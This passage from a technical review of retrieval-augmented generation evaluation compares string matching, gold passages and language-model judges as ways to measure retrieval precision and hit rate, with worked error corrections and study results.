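Fan and colleagues don't define retrieval recall, but they also call it a document hit rate. If it is the same measure as in the earlier studies, the first two agents missed about 23–24% of PopQA questions, compared with 33% for a single ColBERTv2 search. The extra passages explain only part of the difference. Search-o1 received at most about eight passages per question on average, and going from five to eight should lower a 33% miss rate to about 29%. The rest may come from better queries, or from searching again mainly when the first attempt has failed. It could also come from a better retriever,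 so the comparison is only suggestive.

The results for the two graph-based systems are harder to compare because these systems organized text into a network of people, places and other things before searching it. They also built their corpus from documents supplied for the test questions, which probably left fewer irrelevant passages to retrieve by mistake than all of Wikipedia would.

The agents made fewer than two searches per question on average, although the trained ones could make up to five. This is reasonable for PopQA, where most questions need only one fact. But an agent will also stop early if it mistakes an irrelevant passage for a relevant one. For example, a passage about the wrong Michael Shelley clearly states an occupation, so the agent has no obvious reason to search again.

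### Whether misses have become rarer

Miss rates on these datasets fell sharply when dense retrieval replaced keyword search, and the published figures have changed little since. On Natural Questions with five passages, the rate was 57% for BM25 and 35% for DPR in 2020, 32% for ColBERTv2 in 2024, and 31% in the 2025 study. On TriviaQA with 20 passages, it was 33% for BM25 and 21% for DPR in 2020, and 17% in the 2025 study.

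The 2025 study used DPR and Contriever, which were already several years old, because it was about what to do with the passages after retrieval. Its results therefore don't prove that retrieval has stopped improving. Many RAG papers also use older retrievers to compare their results with earlier work, so a recent paper may not use a recent retriever.

There is some evidence that newer embedding models do better. Maekawa and colleagues tested two, GTR and BGE, on their Wikipedia questions. For both common and rare facts, the top passage from these retrievers contained the answer more often than any language model they tested, including GPT-4, gave it from memory. This was not true of BM25. The researchers attribute the difference to GTR and BGE having been trained on Wikipedia question-answering datasets, so the advantage may be smaller on other kinds of text.

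The best evidence of recent progress comes from the search agents, at least on PopQA. A comparable test for Natural Questions and TriviaQA would run a current embedding model on the standard questions and the 2018 passages, with k = 5 and k = 20. Reporting how many of the remaining misses have no matching passage in the corpus would also help. DPR still missed about 15% of questions on both datasets with 100 passages, and no retriever could have found the answer string for some of those.

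## How often string matching is wrong

Errors in string matching carry over into every precision and miss rate that depends on it. People have to read the texts to count false matches (texts wrongly accepted) and missed answers (texts wrongly rejected). Few teams have done this, and most of them used small samples. Several read only texts that contained the answer string, so there is more evidence on false matches than on missed answers.

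### Reading the texts that matched

Joshi and colleagues tested the assumption behind TriviaQA that a document containing the answer string answers the question. They had already removed documents without the string, along with pages from trivia websites, which might print a question next to its answer. One annotator then tried to answer 986 questions from Wikipedia documents and 1,345 from web pages, abstaining when the documents lacked the necessary facts. The documents contained those facts for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions, so string matching was wrong for 20.3% and 24.6% respectively.

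The annotator accepted a document even if it didn't confirm every clue in the question. For example, one question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organized their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. The annotator accepted a document that only names Brigham Young as the city's founder. Under a stricter rule, more string matches would have counted as false.

The sampling margin is about 2.5 percentage points for each figure. A bigger concern is that one person did all the reading. Documents in TriviaQA average 2,895 words, and if the reader overlooks the relevant sentence, the string check will seem less accurate than it is.

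These figures apply to whole documents, so the rate for 100-word passages could be higher or lower. A short passage is less likely to contain the string by accident, but it is also less likely to include all the evidence. Joshi and colleagues found that 40% of 100 sampled Wikipedia examples required information from more than one sentence. If those sentences are split between passages, the passage with the answer string may no longer answer the question.

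The closest check on retrieved passages is much smaller. For *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021) read the passages for 20 Natural Questions training questions where at least one of DPR's top three passages contained an accepted answer. In 30% of cases, the passages with the answer string gave no evidence for the answer. If each question is one case, that is 6 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. DPR had been trained on this part of the dataset, so its results for new questions may be worse.

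One of the 20 questions asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the accepted answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. The only passage with Mendeleev's full name mentions that his work had been published, then describes how John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups. A generator that relied on this passage might well answer "Newlands". Another question asks who plays Skyler in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*. All three passages name the right actress, Paris Berelc, but the printed extracts only list her among the cast, so a reader couldn't tell that she plays Skyler. Retrieval precision for that question is still 100%.

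Asai and colleagues also trained a small language model to separate real evidence from false matches, given the question, the accepted answer and one passage. To check it, they took 50 other questions and sampled up to two passages per question that the model had accepted and two that it had rejected, all containing the answer string. The researchers read these passages and judged that the model was right about 95% of those it accepted and 96% of those it rejected. A program that reads the passage together with the question can therefore detect most false matches. The check doesn't show how common false matches are, because the researchers deliberately sampled similar numbers of accepted and rejected passages.

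False matches did little harm when the team used string matching to label a generator's training data. The generator gave exactly correct answers to 47.3% of the questions in the Natural Questions development set when trained with those labels, compared with 47.9% when trained with labels from the small model.

### The definition of sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, ask whether the retrieved text as a whole has enough information to answer the question. They call this text the context. Their definition is:

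A context is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has at least one plausible answer given the information in that context.

A′ is "plausible" if it could be an answer to the question. For example, if the question asks for a birthplace, A′ has to be a place. The context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if answering requires specialized knowledge that the context doesn't provide.

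The definition of sufficient context doesn't mention the accepted answer, so a working system can apply it to new questions that have no listed answer, and mistakes in a dataset's answer list don't affect the result. A context can therefore be sufficient and wrong. A page that clearly states a false birthplace is sufficient, and so is a passage that gives the occupation of the wrong Michael Shelley, although the string check would reject that passage because it lacks "singer-songwriter".

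Multi-hop questions require the reader to combine several facts, so the context must supply all of them. If the question is where Bob was born, a context that says only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It would be sufficient to say that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A string check accepts both contexts because both contain "New York".

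For an ambiguous question, a sufficient context has to separate the possible meanings and answer the question. Joren and colleagues give the example "What sport does Mia play?" A context is sufficient if it says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, because it answers the question whichever Mia the asker meant.

The context can also be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

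Researchers still use this definition. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) includes it among the methods it compares for detecting gaps in retrieved evidence. However, its yes/no label can't rank two contexts that both fall short. In that study, 26–57% of the compared pairs were ties, depending on the dataset.

### A test on 115 hard cases

Joren and colleagues used their definition to test the string check and four alternatives. They took 115 questions with contexts from PopQA, Natural Questions, FreshQA and EntityQuestions. They deliberately made the set difficult by including multi-hop questions and adding closely related text to the contexts, even when that text didn't answer the question. People labeled each context as sufficient or insufficient without using the accepted answers.

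The string check marked a context as sufficient if it contained an accepted answer. Of the contexts it marked, 87.0% were sufficient (its precision), and it marked 75.8% of the sufficient contexts (its recall). These figures describe the check, not the retriever. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Method | Uses the accepted answer | Sufficient, accepted | Insufficient, accepted | Sufficient, rejected | Insufficient, rejected | Accuracy |
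|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String check | Yes | 47 | 7 | 15 | 46 | 80.9% |
| TRUE-NLI | Yes | 45 | 3 | 17 | 50 | 82.6% |
| FLAMe | No | 58 | 10 | 4 | 43 | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 54 | 7 | 8 | 46 | 87.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example | No | 58 | 4 | 4 | 49 | 93.0% |

The string check wrongly rejected twice as many contexts as it wrongly accepted. Some of the 15 rejections of sufficient contexts may not be errors when measuring retrieval precision, which depends only on whether a context contains an accepted answer. A context about a different person with the same name is sufficient by the paper's definition, but the string check correctly rejects it because it lacks the accepted answer. The paper doesn't report how many of the 15 are like this.

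TRUE-NLI is an entailment model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It accepted a context if the text implied an accepted answer. This is stricter than requiring the text to contain the answer string, which is consistent with the model making fewer false acceptances and more misses. It got two more cases right than the string check, a difference that could easily be chance. Its result is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose its cut-off score to do well on the same 115 cases.

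The language models made fewer errors than the string check, even though they weren't given the accepted answers. The string check made 22 errors, while Gemini made 8 when its prompt included one worked example and 15 when it didn't. FLAMe, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, made 14 errors, and in 10 of them it accepted an insufficient context. It read long contexts in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and the researchers counted the whole context as sufficient if FLAMe accepted any chunk, so each extra chunk added another chance of a false acceptance.

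Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an estimate of a share. With the example, Gemini made four errors in each direction, so it estimated the share of sufficient contexts exactly right, at 54%. The string check's estimate was 47%, because it missed more contexts than it wrongly accepted.

With only 115 cases, the string check's error rates are uncertain. It accepts about 64–85% of sufficient contexts and rejects about 75–94% of insufficient ones (95% ranges). Error rates may also differ on ordinary retrieved text, because the researchers chose these cases to be hard.

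### Gaps in the answer lists

Checks of answers written by language models suggest that string matching misses many correct answers because the lists of accepted answers are incomplete. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) scored answers to TriviaQA and Natural Questions by comparing them with the accepted answers, allowing small differences in spelling. In a human review of 1,200 of the results, the rate was 1.3% for false matches and 30.1% for missed matches. Incomplete alias lists accounted for 57% of the missed matches.

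The false-match rate is low partly because a model's answer is usually short and contains little else that could match, while a passage contains many more names and numbers. The gaps in the alias lists affect passages too. Another 32% of the missed matches came from long-winded answers, but length would be less of a problem for a check that searches a whole passage for the string.

Asai and colleagues read 50 apparent errors by a generator on Natural Questions and attributed 23 of them to the dataset, for reasons such as a missing alias or a highly ambiguous question. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a model answered a question about Jeanie Buss's father with "Jerry Buss", but the accepted answer was his full name, "Gerald Hatten Buss".

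Longer answer lists would also produce more false matches. In an example from *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (2020), the possible answers to a question include "Diary of a Mad Diva", which is related to the comedian Joan Rivers but doesn't answer the question. Any document that mentions that title would match.

### Correcting an observed share

If the error rates of a check are known, a simple formula can correct the share it reports. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two rates:

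- **Sensitivity** is the share of texts with the answer that the check accepts. In the 115-case test, this was 47/62, or 75.8%.
- **Specificity** is the share of texts without the answer that the check rejects. In the test, this was 46/53, or 86.8%.

The observed share of matches includes both correct and false matches:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in this way:

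true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the Google study, about 30% of the passages matched. With the error rates from the test, the corrected share is

(0.30 + 0.868 − 1) / (0.758 + 0.868 − 1) ≈ 0.27

The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 passages.

| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage answers the question | 203 | 65 | 268 |
| Passage does not answer it | 97 | 635 | 732 |
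| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The correction is small because the 97 false matches and 65 missed answers largely cancel out. Yet almost a third of the matches are false, compared with 13% in the test. The string check's error rates are the same in both cases, but only 27% of these passages answer the question, compared with 54% of the contexts in the test. More passages can therefore produce a false match, and fewer can produce a correct one. The check's precision depends on how good the retrieval is, so a figure from one set of passages doesn't carry over to another.

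With these error rates, the string check overstates the true share when that share is below about 35% and understates it when the share is higher. It would therefore make a poor retriever look somewhat better than it is and a good one somewhat worse.

The 27% is only an illustration, because the test scored whole contexts and the Google study counted single passages. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a study of automated error detection. Its sensitivity figure was for patterns of errors, but was used to correct a share of single conversation turns. The paper presents the corrected result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

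The mismatch could even reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose each insufficient context in the test had ten passages, and false matches occurred independently in each. A false-match rate of 13% for the whole context would then mean a rate of only about 1.4% per passage. With that rate and the same sensitivity, the corrected share would be

(0.30 + 0.986 − 1) / (0.758 + 0.986 − 1) ≈ 0.38

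The true share would then be higher than the observed 30%. Neither corrected figure is a good estimate for the Google passages, and the test can't show whether the string check overstated or understated their quality.

The size of the test adds more uncertainty. Even if its error rates applied to single passages, the 95% range for the corrected share would be about 15–38%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here the denominator is 0.626, so the formula multiplies any sampling error in the observed share by about 1.6.

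The formula also gives a negative share, which is impossible, when fewer than 13.2% of passages match. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct a language model's judgments, sets negative results to zero. A negative result often means that the error rates don't apply to the data. When Okapi retrieved 200 news articles per TREC question, only about 7% matched the answer patterns, so a false-match rate of 13% can't be right for those articles.

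A better correction would measure both error rates on a sample of the same passages. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for language-model judges, using human-labeled examples. For the Google study, people could read a few hundred of the 10,420 passages, including some without a match, to find missed answers.

### Why false matches inflate the hit rate

False matches can affect the hit rate much more than precision, because a single one is enough to turn a miss into a hit. If each passage that doesn't answer the question has a chance f of a false match, and the passages are independent, the chance of at least one false match in k passages is

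1 − (1 − f)^k

If 2% of passages that aren't useful falsely match the answer (f = 2%) and the system retrieves 10 passages (k = 10), then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, of questions with no useful passage still count as hits. This share rises to 33% with 20 passages and 87% with 100. By contrast, false matches add at most 2 percentage points to precision.

In the Google study, about 30% of questions had no match in ten passages. If 18% of the questions without a useful passage had matched by accident, the true miss rate would be about 30% / 0.82, or 37%. This calculation ignores answers that string matching failed to detect, which make the observed miss rate too high.

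Missed answers usually have less effect on the hit rate, because another passage may contain an accepted form of the answer. Suppose three of the ten passages answer the question and the string check misses each one 24% of the time. If these errors were independent, the check would miss all three only about 1.4% of the time. However, an alias missing from the list can make the check miss all three.

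False matches also tend to occur on the same question, which limits how much they inflate the hit rate. All three passages about *Lab Rats: Elite Force* matched for the same reason, but they produced only one hit. If an average false-match rate of 2% came entirely from questions whose passages all matched, only 2% of the questions without a useful passage would become hits. With ten passages per question, a 2% rate therefore probably turns between 2% and 18% of those questions into hits.

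The Google results also rule out a high rate of independent false matches. If each passage without the answer had a 13% chance of a false match, only 24% of questions would have no match in ten passages, even if none of the passages contained the answer. In fact, about 30% of questions had no match. Either false matches were less common in those passages than in the 115 contexts, or they were concentrated in certain questions.

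### Human judgments of 500 passages

In *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) needed reliable labels to test Sparse RAG, a system that discards irrelevant passages before generating an answer. They took 50 questions from Natural Questions, with 10 retrieved passages each, and had three human raters judge every passage, including those without the answer string.

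The majority of raters considered 30% of the 500 passages relevant. A specialist then reviewed the passages on which the raters had disagreed, which added six relevant passages and raised the share to 31%. Zhu and colleagues asked the raters whether the passage "can help answer the question", according to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper. They let the raters use the accepted answers as a hint but told them not to decide just by looking for the answer in the passage.

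All three raters agreed on 351 of the 500 passages, and about 81 of these were relevant. They disagreed on the other 149, about half of which were labeled relevant in the end. The overall share of relevant passages would be 16% if all the disputed passages were irrelevant and 46% if all were relevant.

The raters also flagged 15 of the 50 questions as difficult to label. One is about what type of car a Jeep is. The accepted answers include "sport utility vehicles" but not "SUV" or the singular "sport utility vehicle", so the token match would reject a passage that used only one of those terms. Another question is about where *The Great Gatsby* takes place, and the only accepted answer is "Long Island of 1922", so a passage with just "Long Island" fails.

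The raters' final share of 31% is close to the roughly 30% of passages that matched in the Google study. This only weakly supports the string-match figure, because the two studies used different passages and the Google figure also covers three other datasets. The raters also used a looser criterion, since a passage can help answer a question without fully answering it. With only 50 questions, the 95% range for their figure is about 24–38%.

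Relevant passages were also unevenly spread across questions, as matches were in the Google study. The share of relevant passages per question had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, compared with the roughly 15 points expected if every passage had an independent 31% chance of being relevant. String matching therefore probably doesn't explain all of the clustering in the Google study.

Two methods can give the same share while disagreeing about many passages. In the example with 1,000 passages, the observed and corrected shares differ by only 3 points, but the string check is wrong about 162 passages. Zhu and colleagues have released their labels, so researchers could run the string check on the same 500 passages and count its errors. This would give the check's sensitivity and specificity for single passages from an ordinary search, which the 115-case test can't provide.

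## Gold passages and language-model judges as alternatives

Researchers can also check whether the retriever returned a gold passage, one that annotators marked as evidence when they built the dataset, or have a language model judge whether each passage answers the question. Unlike a search for the answer string, both methods can reject a passage that contains the string by chance. But gold labels leave out a lot of good evidence, and language models tend to accept too many passages.

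### Scoring against gold passages

A dataset with gold passages stores a list of them for each question. If g_q of the k retrieved passages are on the list for question q, then

gold precision(q) = g_q / k

The article about winemaking near Vesuvius wouldn't count here, because no careful annotator would mark it as evidence of which volcano destroyed Pompeii. However, the program treats every unmarked passage as irrelevant, even if nobody has read it. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of the Natural Questions training set that has about one gold passage per question. With k = 10, a single gold passage caps precision at 10%, even if all ten results answer the question.

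Gold labels therefore suit the hit rate better than precision. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *EvidenT* to test a Bloomberg assistant that answers questions from company documents. They asked experts for documents sufficient to answer each question rather than a complete list, which would have taken too long. An answer passed if it cited at least one of these documents, and citing others did not lower its score.

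### How much evidence goes unmarked

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DuReader_retrieval*, looked for relevant passages left unmarked in a Chinese dataset built from searches on Baidu. They pooled the results of five retrievers, used another model to pick the five best passages for each query, and had annotators check them. The annotators found at least one unmarked relevant passage for 71.53% of queries. The average number of marked passages per query rose from 2.43 to 4.91. Because the annotators checked only five passages per query, they probably missed others.

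However, a program created the original labels in that dataset by comparing paragraphs with human-written answers. It accepted any paragraph containing a span that overlapped an answer with an F1 score of at least 0.5. The 71.53% therefore shows how incomplete those automatic labels were, and the figure for hand-marked passages could be different.

Thakur and colleagues looked for the same problem in Natural Questions, using GPT-4o-mini to flag possible gaps and the stronger GPT-4o to check them. GPT-4o found at least one unmarked relevant passage for 19,199 of 58,568 training questions, or 33%. Some of these are the judge's mistakes. In another dataset, it accepted a passage about *Food & Wine* for a question asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine. Gold passages can also be wrong. For a question about when the world's premier ice hockey league was established,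 one gold passage gives 1997, the year a team in Minnesota was founded. An unmarked passage gives the correct year, 1917.

Incomplete labels can lower the measured scores of good retrievers most. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines searches made during conversations where the retrieved set contains no gold document. A language model judged 28% of these sets sufficient for BM25 and 72% for a stronger retriever that combines several methods. Correcting for the judge's leniency lowered the figures only to 25% and 70%. Some of the documents counted as wrong were near-exact copies of a gold document, stored under a different identifier.

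More thorough labeling can leave few relevant passages unlabeled. For *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory protocols, researchers judged the unlabeled results among the top ten from 19 retrievers for 300 queries. Only 1.86% of these were relevant, and adding them to the labels hardly changed the ranking of the retrievers.

### Comparing retrievers with incomplete labels

Comparisons between retrievers would still be fair if missing labels lowered every retriever's score by the same share. In *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by building a dataset with nearly complete labels and then hiding most of them. Each of its 1,196 queries asks for members of a group, such as camouflage artists of the First World War, and a passage is relevant if it shows that someone or something belongs to the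 group. The researchers collected candidate passages by following Wikipedia's links and had GPT-4 judge about 250,000 of them, which gave an average of about 50 relevant passages per query.

They ranked 12 retrievers by the share of relevant passages in the top 20 results, first with all the labels and then with only one relevant passage per query. The error rate is the share of retriever pairs whose order changed:

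error rate = pairs in the wrong order / all pairs

| How the researchers chose the one passage | Error rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.2% |
| From the most-linked article | 15.1% |
| Shortest passage | 15.1% |
| Longest passage | 22.75% |
| First relevant result from one of the retrievers | 19.2% on average |

Of the 66 pairs that 12 retrievers form, random selection put about 2 in the wrong order, while choosing the longest passage put 15 in the wrong order. Random selection is rarely practical, because annotators would have to read a huge number of irrelevant passages before finding a relevant one. Annotators usually start from search results, which favors retrievers similar to the one that produced the results. For example, the keyword retriever QLD ranked first (excluding BM25 itself) when BM25 had supplied the marked passages, but last when DPR had supplied them.

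Restoring about 20% of the labels reduced the error rate to roughly 10% for retrievers that differed clearly. For retrievers with similar scores, nearly all the labels were needed. These queries have far more relevant passages than most short factual questions, so the effect may be smaller on Natural Questions. Still, a small lead measured with one gold passage per question is weak evidence that one retriever is better.

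### Asking a language model

A judge prompt typically contains the question, one passage and a definition of each grade. The model may answer yes or no, or give a grade that the researchers convert to yes or no. Precision is then the number of passages marked yes divided by k, the number of passages retrieved.

Including the accepted answer in the prompt helps the judge reject a passage about the wrong person. Without the answer, the judge works for any question but may accept a false statement, as with the sufficient-context labels. Both versions did well in the small tests described earlier, but results have been more mixed in larger comparisons with human labels.

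### Inflated relevance scores

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors on passages from two TREC contests held in 2019 and 2020. The table shows the results when the models had to choose between "relevant" and "non-relevant".

| Model | Overrated, 2019 | Underrated, 2019 | Net inflation, 2019 | Net inflation, 2020 | κ, 2019 |
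|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 7.7 points | 12.4 points | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 34.1 points | 43.1 points | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.1 points | 18.0 points | 0.37 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 14.5 points | 20.6 points | 0.42 |

Net inflation, the overrated share minus the underrated share, is the number of percentage points by which the judge overstates the share of relevant passages. If 30% of a set of passages were relevant and Qwen made errors at its 2019 rates, it would label about 44% of them relevant.

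The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two judges agree on a share p_o of the passages and would agree on a share p_e by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Llama has the lowest inflation even though its kappa is lower than Mistral's or Qwen's, because many of its errors cancel out.

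On a four-grade scale, the models overrated 45–67% of passages. Most of these errors were small, such as calling an irrelevant passage "related". The models' confidence didn't help find the errors, since in the yes/no test every model gave its wrong answers an average probability above 95%.

Yu and colleagues also tested how rewording the passages affected their grades, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite them and check that the meaning had stayed the same. Switching between active and passive voice made little difference. Shortening a passage lowered its grade. Lengthening it tended to raise the grade of a poor passage and could lower the grade of a good one.

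In another test, they added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence could be:

- **An answer in other words.** It says that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives. Most models gave such passages only a middling grade, although they now answered the query.
- **The query's words without an answer.** It says that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping. This raised the grades from some models, including Gemma, but Qwen mostly still gave the lowest grade.
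- **The query itself.** Gemma then gave the top grade to most of the irrelevant passages. Mistral and Qwen were more resistant.

Search results usually share words with the question even when they don't answer it, so a judge that relies on shared words to measure retrieval will make many of the same mistakes as the retriever.

The four models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers used one family of prompts, so the exact rates don't apply to stronger judges. But stronger models also tend to err by accepting passages. When Rassin and colleagues had people review GPT-4's labels, the reviewers rejected 141 of 650 "relevant" labels and only 57 of 650 "not relevant" ones. The reviewers could see GPT-4's label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

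Specialized subjects may be even harder for language-model judges. Kabra and colleagues at Bloomberg found a correlation of only 0.3 between a language model's relevance judgments and those of people. They think the judge lacked enough subject knowledge. They report this briefly in an appendix that doesn't name the judge model, and the human evaluation covered just 50 queries with two annotators. Their definition of "relevant" also required the whole passage to bear on the query, which may have lowered the agreement. The result is a good reason to test a judge on company documents before using it, but it is weak evidence of how judges perform on questions from Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

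### Evidence in favor of judges

Language-model judges are better at ranking search systems than at labeling individual passages. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports kappa values of up to 0.45 with TREC's assessors, which is moderate agreement. But the best rankings based on the models' labels had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 to 0.94 with those based on human labels, so about 3–8% of system pairs were in a different order. The figure was 15–23% when Rassin and colleagues chose a single gold passage in a non-random way, though the comparison is rough because the collections differ.

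Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern with long, complex queries. A group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the competing retrieval systems much as the human assessors did, with the same two systems at the top. On individual passages, however, the best automatic judge gave the same grade as the assessors only 34% of the time (kappa 0.21). The scale had five grades and a difference of one grade counted as a disagreement, so agreement was harder to reach than on a yes/no decision.

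A poor labeler can still produce a good ranking. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of relevant passages and 25% of irrelevant ones, whichever retriever they come from. By the earlier formula for an observed share, a retriever with a true precision of 20% then scores 38%, and one with 30% scores 44.5%. The order is right, but both scores are far too high, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.5. This judge could help choose between the two retrievers, but not estimate how many passages answer the question.

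The order can also be wrong if the error rates differ between retrievers. This could happen if one retriever returns passages that repeat the question's words, or if the judge is also the model that ranked the passages. Rankings based on precision may be especially prone to this problem. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), model and human labels gave similar rankings on several measures in earlier Portuguese tests, but not on precision over the top ten results.

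Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested ready-made judging tools on 96 questions about a telecommunications business. Annotators marked the text that served as evidence for each question. One tool's scores had a correlation above 0.5 with the share of this text that the retriever found, even though the tool did not use the annotations. Brabant warns that such correlations can mislead when a study tests only one system. A tool that measured only how easy each question was might also correlate with good results, but it would give every system the same score.

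### One question with three different scores

Suppose a retriever, asked who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba, returns three passages. The accepted answer is "Linda Davis", and annotators marked only the article on the song as gold.

| Passage | String match | Gold passage | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on the song, naming both singers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biography of Linda Davis that mentions the duet | Yes | No | Yes |
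| Biography of the singer Hillary Scott that names Linda Davis as her mother | Yes | No | No |
| **Precision** | **100%** | **33%** | **67%** |

A reader would agree with the judge that two of the passages answer the question. String matching counts the biography of Hillary Scott because it contains the name, and the gold list omits a biography of Linda Davis that answers the question. A more lenient judge might accept all three passages, because the remaining one is also about country singers.

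If the second passage called the singer only "Davis", string matching would also give 67%, but it would count the biography of Hillary Scott instead of the passage that answers the question.

### Choosing a method

| | String matching | Gold passages | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost for new search results** | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, once people have marked the passages | A fee or computing time for each passage |
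| **Known answers** | Required | Not required, but each question needs marked passages | Optional |
| **Repeatability** | Exact with the same code, answers and text | Exact while the corpus and its passages stay the same | Depends on the model version and prompt |
| **Long answers** | Poor | Good if the labels cover every part of the answer | Possible, but individual grades are unreliable |

Rassin and colleagues spent about $3,000 on GPT-4, including the cost of writing the queries, or roughly 1.2 cents per judged passage. They paid human raters 7 cents per task. At those prices, judging the 10,420 passages from the Google study would cost about $125 with the model and $730 with one human rater per passage. A researcher could therefore have the model judge every passage and pay people to check a sample. Even a large number of model labels can't replace that check. *The RAT* (2026) finds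 that labels from GPT-4o-mini added little information to 200 human-labeled examples, because the model accepted too many bad results.

Gold passages work poorly for live web search because pages change and new ones appear that no annotator has seen. Language-model judges can grade new pages, but replacing the model can change the results. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% with one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% with another. Researchers who want to compare results over several years would need to keep the old model or relabel the old passages. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) proposes having a language model write a short grading program for each topic. People can inspect the program, and it always gives the same passage the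 same grade.

For long answers, Upadhyay and colleagues divided each query into smaller topics and graded passages by how many they covered. A query about sport and society, for example, included athletes' pay, inclusion and the influence of business, which no single answer string could cover. A passage covering one topic got a 2, and a passage covering four or more got a 4, the top grade. Human grading was slow, and the assessors covered only 22 of the 105 queries.

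## Whether retrieval precision predicts a correct answer

Retrieval precision and hit rate describe the retrieved passages, but users care about the final answer. Questions with more matching passages tend to be answered correctly more often, partly because some questions are easier both to search for and to answer from memory.

### Accuracy at different levels of precision

In the Google study, Wang and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers without any passages to its answers after reading the ten passages, and grouped the questions by retrieval precision. Retrieval generally helped when precision was at least 20%, or two matching passages out of ten. When precision was close to zero, the model did much worse with the passages than without them.

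Their two worked examples fall on either side of this threshold. For the question about *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, which had four matching passages, retrieval corrected the model's closed-book answer. For the question about the Oscars, which had only one, the model's closed-book answer was correct, but it gave no answer when the passages were provided.

The table gives Claude's accuracy on each dataset, with the miss rates from the same searches.

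| Dataset | Miss rate | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with passages | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34% | 47.1% | 44.4% | −8 of 295 |
| TriviaQA | 18% | 82.0% | 76.7% | −15 of 283 |
| BioASQ | 24% | 50.4% | 58.0% | +22 of 286 |
| PopQA | 50% | 29.8% | 36.0% | +11 of 178 |
| All four | 30% | 54.5% | 55.5% | +10 of 1,042 |

These results are for a 2024 model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-Large, also from 2024, lost accuracy on the same two datasets and gained on the other two. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model that could answer fewer of the questions without retrieval, gained almost 10 points on Natural Questions. Newer models can answer more questions without retrieval and may be less affected by bad passages, so the 20% threshold may not apply to them.

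Across the four datasets, accuracy with passages was higher where the miss rate was lower. But the datasets rank in the same order by closed-book accuracy, which is measured without passages. The miss rate also does not predict how much retrieval helps. Adding passages lowered accuracy most on TriviaQA, which had the lowest miss rate, and raised it on PopQA, which had the highest.

The effect of retrieval depends on how much the model already knows. Let c be its closed-book accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that the passages correct, and s the share of its right answers that they spoil. Then

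change in accuracy = (1 − c) × r − c × s

Of Claude's closed-book answers on TriviaQA, 51 were wrong and 232 were right, so retrieval had few errors to correct and many right answers it could turn wrong. On PopQA, 125 were wrong and only 53 were right. Retrieval therefore probably needs higher precision to help on questions that the model knows well. This doesn't explain the loss on Natural Questions, where more than half of the closed-book answers were wrong. The higher miss rate there may partly explain it.

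The grading method also makes precision look like a better predictor than it is. Wang and colleagues checked both the answers and the passages for the same accepted strings. If those strings include "Gerald Hatten Buss" but not "Jerry Buss", passages with only the shorter name don't match, and a model that copies it from them is marked wrong. A missing string therefore lowers both precision and accuracy for the same question.

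### Answers that retrieval corrected or spoiled

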